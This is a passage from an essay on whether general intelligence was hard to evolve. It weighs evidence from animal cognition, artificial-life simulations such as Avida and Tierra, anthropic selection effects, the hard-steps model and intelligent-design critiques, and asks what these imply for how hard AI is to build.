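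Abilities short of general intelligence provide a third kind of evidence. Intelligence could be hard to evolve for many reasons, and ruling out some of them makes it less likely that it is hard at all. Shulman and Bostrom apply this reasoning to animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent. Abilities that evolved several times from such a simple start probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

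*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, goes slightly too far in describing these animals as unbiased evidence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that all these lineages inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and that ancestor's neurons may have had some extraordinarily lucky feature. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that does not scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program's methods are of little use outside chess.

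Simulations could rule out possible obstacles in the same way, but their results so far are mixed. Simple memory evolved easily in Avida, while learning appeared in only 7% of the populations with predictable trails. In the robot experiments that Floreano and Keller reviewed, performance stopped improving after a few hundred generations. It is unclear whether this was because the robots had only a handful of neurons or because the genetic encoding was inadequate.

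Traits that evolved repeatedly on Earth also provide a check on the simulations. Hannun cites evidence that multicellular organisms evolved from single cells at least 25 times, so the step probably did not require extraordinary luck. Yet Network Tierra's designers had to build several cell types into their first organism, and DISHTINY's rules already let cells form groups and rewarded them for it. Human-level intelligence evolved only once on Earth. If a simulated world cannot produce even multicellular bodies unaided, its failure to produce intelligence is weak evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve.

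### Standish's point about observers

In his paper on complexity in Tierra, Standish remarked that life on Earth is subject to the anthropic principle but "no artificial life model is". The anthropic principle is that whatever we observe must be compatible with our existence, which causes an observation selection effect.

Standish argues in *Evolution in the Multiverse* that our evolutionary history had to end with complex, self-aware organisms, because otherwise nobody would be studying it, and that it most likely began with simple ones. We should therefore expect to find growing complexity in our past even if such growth is very rare. A simulated world does not have to produce observers for us to study it. If such growth is rare, most worlds would plateau, so Tierra's plateau needs no special explanation.

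Standish makes this argument using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible history happens somewhere, but it works equally well for a universe with a great many planets. He goes too far when he also applies it to all life on Earth, on the grounds that the process that produced us would produce other organisms too. In a talk called *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were absurdly hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it in bats, since our existence doesn't depend on sonar.

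Shulman and Bostrom give a numerical example of a similar case. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second theory 100 times as probable as the first. Finding intelligence on Earth gives us no such evidence about how often intelligence evolves, because every planet with observers has it.

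This calculation treats Earth as a random pick from the planets that have observers, which applies what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Some also adopt the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more observers like us exist. That would make non-hard intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as Hard Intelligence before we considered any evidence from fossils or computers. The record of simulations could then help us decide only whether evolving intelligence takes little or a lot of computation. But the self-indication assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we initially give that any chance at all, which seems a good reason not to rely on it here.

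### What Earth's history cannot measure

Under the self-sampling assumption, the timing of evolution puts a limit on how many hard steps there were. A hard step is one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If one such step is needed, the chance that it has happened by time *t* is proportional to *t*. If *n* are needed, one after another, the chance is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within their habitable time *T*, therefore,

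share that have succeeded by time t = (t / T)ⁿ

Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and Earth will probably stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. The formula gives the share of successful planets that would have got there as early as Earth did:

| Number of hard steps | Share as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | about 3 in 10 billion |

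A path with dozens of hard steps is therefore very unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom take this model from Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson. They conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, with at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

However, the model gives almost no information about how hard each step was. Hanson compares the steps to locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only about the successes, a lock that normally takes a million years to pick will have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten hours.

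Simulations could fill this gap because researchers can count the runs in which intelligence doesn't evolve. They can't do this for planets, because a planet where intelligence never evolved has no one on it to observe the failure. If intelligence evolved in 1% of well-designed simulated worlds, the chance of it evolving in none of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 failures would be fairly good evidence that the true rate was below 1%.

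The researcher gains this advantage only if the worlds could have produced general intelligence. Geb's agents cannot learn during their lives, and Tierra's programs face no problems that require thought, so neither world would have produced it even if it were easy to evolve. Three hundred such runs do not change the odds between the hypotheses, and a million would not change them either.

A simulation also avoids the selection effect only for the steps that evolve within it. Simulations that start with neural networks copy a design that evolved once on Earth, perhaps by great luck. If intelligence evolved in one of them, that would not show that neurons are easy to evolve.

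The origin of replicators is the main candidate for a hard step in evolution that has happened in simulations without human help. Replicators have repeatedly arisen from random code, though how easily depends on the programming language. Standish's list of possible hard steps also included sex, complex cells, multicellular bodies and perhaps self-awareness. He thought the laws of a simulated world might have to evolve before these steps could happen in it.

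### The intelligent-design reading

Advocates of intelligent design go further and conclude from the record that mutation and selection cannot build complex organisms at all. A critic in Science and Culture argues this in response to a book by Christoph Adami, one of Avida's creators.

The critic begins with VENUS, an earlier version of Core Wars with mutations. Its programs overwrote one another until the surviving fragments were too short to reproduce. People had invented many clever strategies for Core Wars, but evolution in VENUS found none of them. Tierra did better, though mostly by removing code, duplicating it or making small adjustments. Adami thinks Tierra stalled because its world contained nothing for programs to exploit. The critic replies that the programs could interact in many ways, and that Network Tierra stalled too.

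The critic argues that Avida succeeded only because people guided it. Adami wanted programs that could add numbers, but rewarding addition alone did not work. Addition evolved only after he rewarded programs first for reading and writing numbers, and later for writing out a number they had read. The critic concludes that all these simulations "point to design".

Much of the description is accurate. Standish's measurements also showed no growth of complexity in Tierra, and people did choose Avida's rewards. But the conclusion assumes that if natural selection could produce complex life, it would have done so in runs of this size. If intelligence needs much larger runs or is hard to evolve, Darwinian evolution would have failed in these simulations too, so the failures give no reason to prefer design. The hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve does not need a designer either, because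 it implies that mutation and selection produce intelligence very rarely and that people exist to ask about it only where it has evolved.

The claim about Network Tierra is also too simple. Its organisms did not achieve the growth Ray wanted, but they kept their specialised cells. The main thing to find in their network was still spare processor time.

Adami guided evolution only by choosing which results were rewarded. Mutation and selection found the code that produced them. Lenski and colleagues answered a similar complaint by pointing out that evolutionary theory itself requires useful intermediate steps. For example, a patch of skin that can only tell light from dark is useful to an animal long before it has an eye. The critic could fairly ask whether natural environments contain enough such steps toward a particular organ or ability. Avida doesn't show whether they do, because people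 supplied its steps, but a missing step would be a limitation of the environment, not of mutation and selection.

In a related argument quoted by Mind Matters News (2020), Eric Holloway compares evolution to a word ladder, a game in which players turn one word into another by changing a letter at a time. He points out that the route quickly becomes impossible, and argues that changing one DNA sequence into another should be far harder. But most English words have one spelling, whereas a Tierran program with 20 instructions that don't matter has 32²⁰ equivalent versions, each a single change away from different programs. Evolution can drift among these versions until a useful change is close by.

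Holloway also says that he and Robert Marks proved that algorithms cannot generate endless novelty. The title of their paper, *Observation of Unbounded Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms is Unknowable*, makes a weaker claim. Novelty could be endless even if no one could confirm it, and a program that counts upwards produces new numbers forever. Life on Earth has produced only a finite amount of novelty, so a limit on endless novelty would not show that life needed help.

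The Nature Institute's *Digital Evolution?* raises the opposite doubt, that the logic of a programmer's closed world may have no bearing on real organisms. If so, neither Avida's successes nor Tierra's failures are evidence for or against Darwin's theory.

### From hard to evolve to hard to build

Even if intelligence was hard to evolve, it would not follow that AI is hard to build. Engineers can probably do what was easy for evolution, but they can also do things that evolution could not. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples. People can plan and use theory, while mutation can explore only nearby improvements. Hannun adds the wheel, which is simple to design but may have evolved only once, in the rotating tail that some bacteria use to swim.

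Evolution therefore sets an upper limit on how hard AI is to build. If evolution's route to intelligence was hard, that limit is too high to be useful. People who expected AI because evolution produced us would then have one less reason to expect it, though this would not be a reason to think AI is impossible.

Which evolutionary steps were hard also matters. Hannun cites the biochemist Nick Lane's argument that complex cells began with an extremely unlikely merger of two simpler ones, and that large, complex organisms depended on it. Engineers can ignore that step because they already have computers. If the lucky step was the design of early nervous systems, engineers can study animals that inherited that design. A hard step between apes and humans would be a more serious obstacle, although the timing of evolution allows at most one there. Shulman warns that if the hard steps came earlier,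 AI might go from the level of a mouse or chimpanzee to the human level with little notice.

Some people expect AI to be hard for reasons that do not depend on evolution. *Computation complexity of AGI design* compares the task to NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of such a problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The essay suggests that mathematics may rule out any such "magic wand", but concedes that this argument is rather vague. Even problems with no fast general solution often have many easy cases, and engineers need only one design that works.

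Machine learning is now the main reason to doubt that AI must be hard to build if intelligence was hard to evolve. Engineers trained today's large language models without retracing evolution, using gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust a network's weights to reduce its errors. These models can write software, prove theorems and answer questions in almost any field. People disagree about whether this is general intelligence, but it is far closer than anything that has evolved from scratch in a computer. Training them took a tiny fraction of the computing that even the least demanding simulation of Earth's nervous systems would need.

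The counterargument is that these models learned from human writing. If evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce people, the models benefited from that luck, because their training data came from the minds it produced. Their success is therefore little evidence about what a world without minds would produce, and the same is true of AlphaEvolve's results, because AlphaEvolve starts from such models. People also learn most of what they know from others, but human culture began with brains that had no human culture to learn from.

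This objection matters little for forecasting AI, since engineers do have human writing to train on, unless models turn out to be unable to get far beyond what people already know. But it is a serious problem for estimating how hard intelligence is to evolve. Gradient descent found a smooth path to many human abilities, but it had calculated slopes and human examples, and evolution had neither. AdA, the agent that DeepMind trained on simulated tasks, is a somewhat closer comparison because it learned by trial and error instead of from human writing, though its designers still had to supply the tasks.
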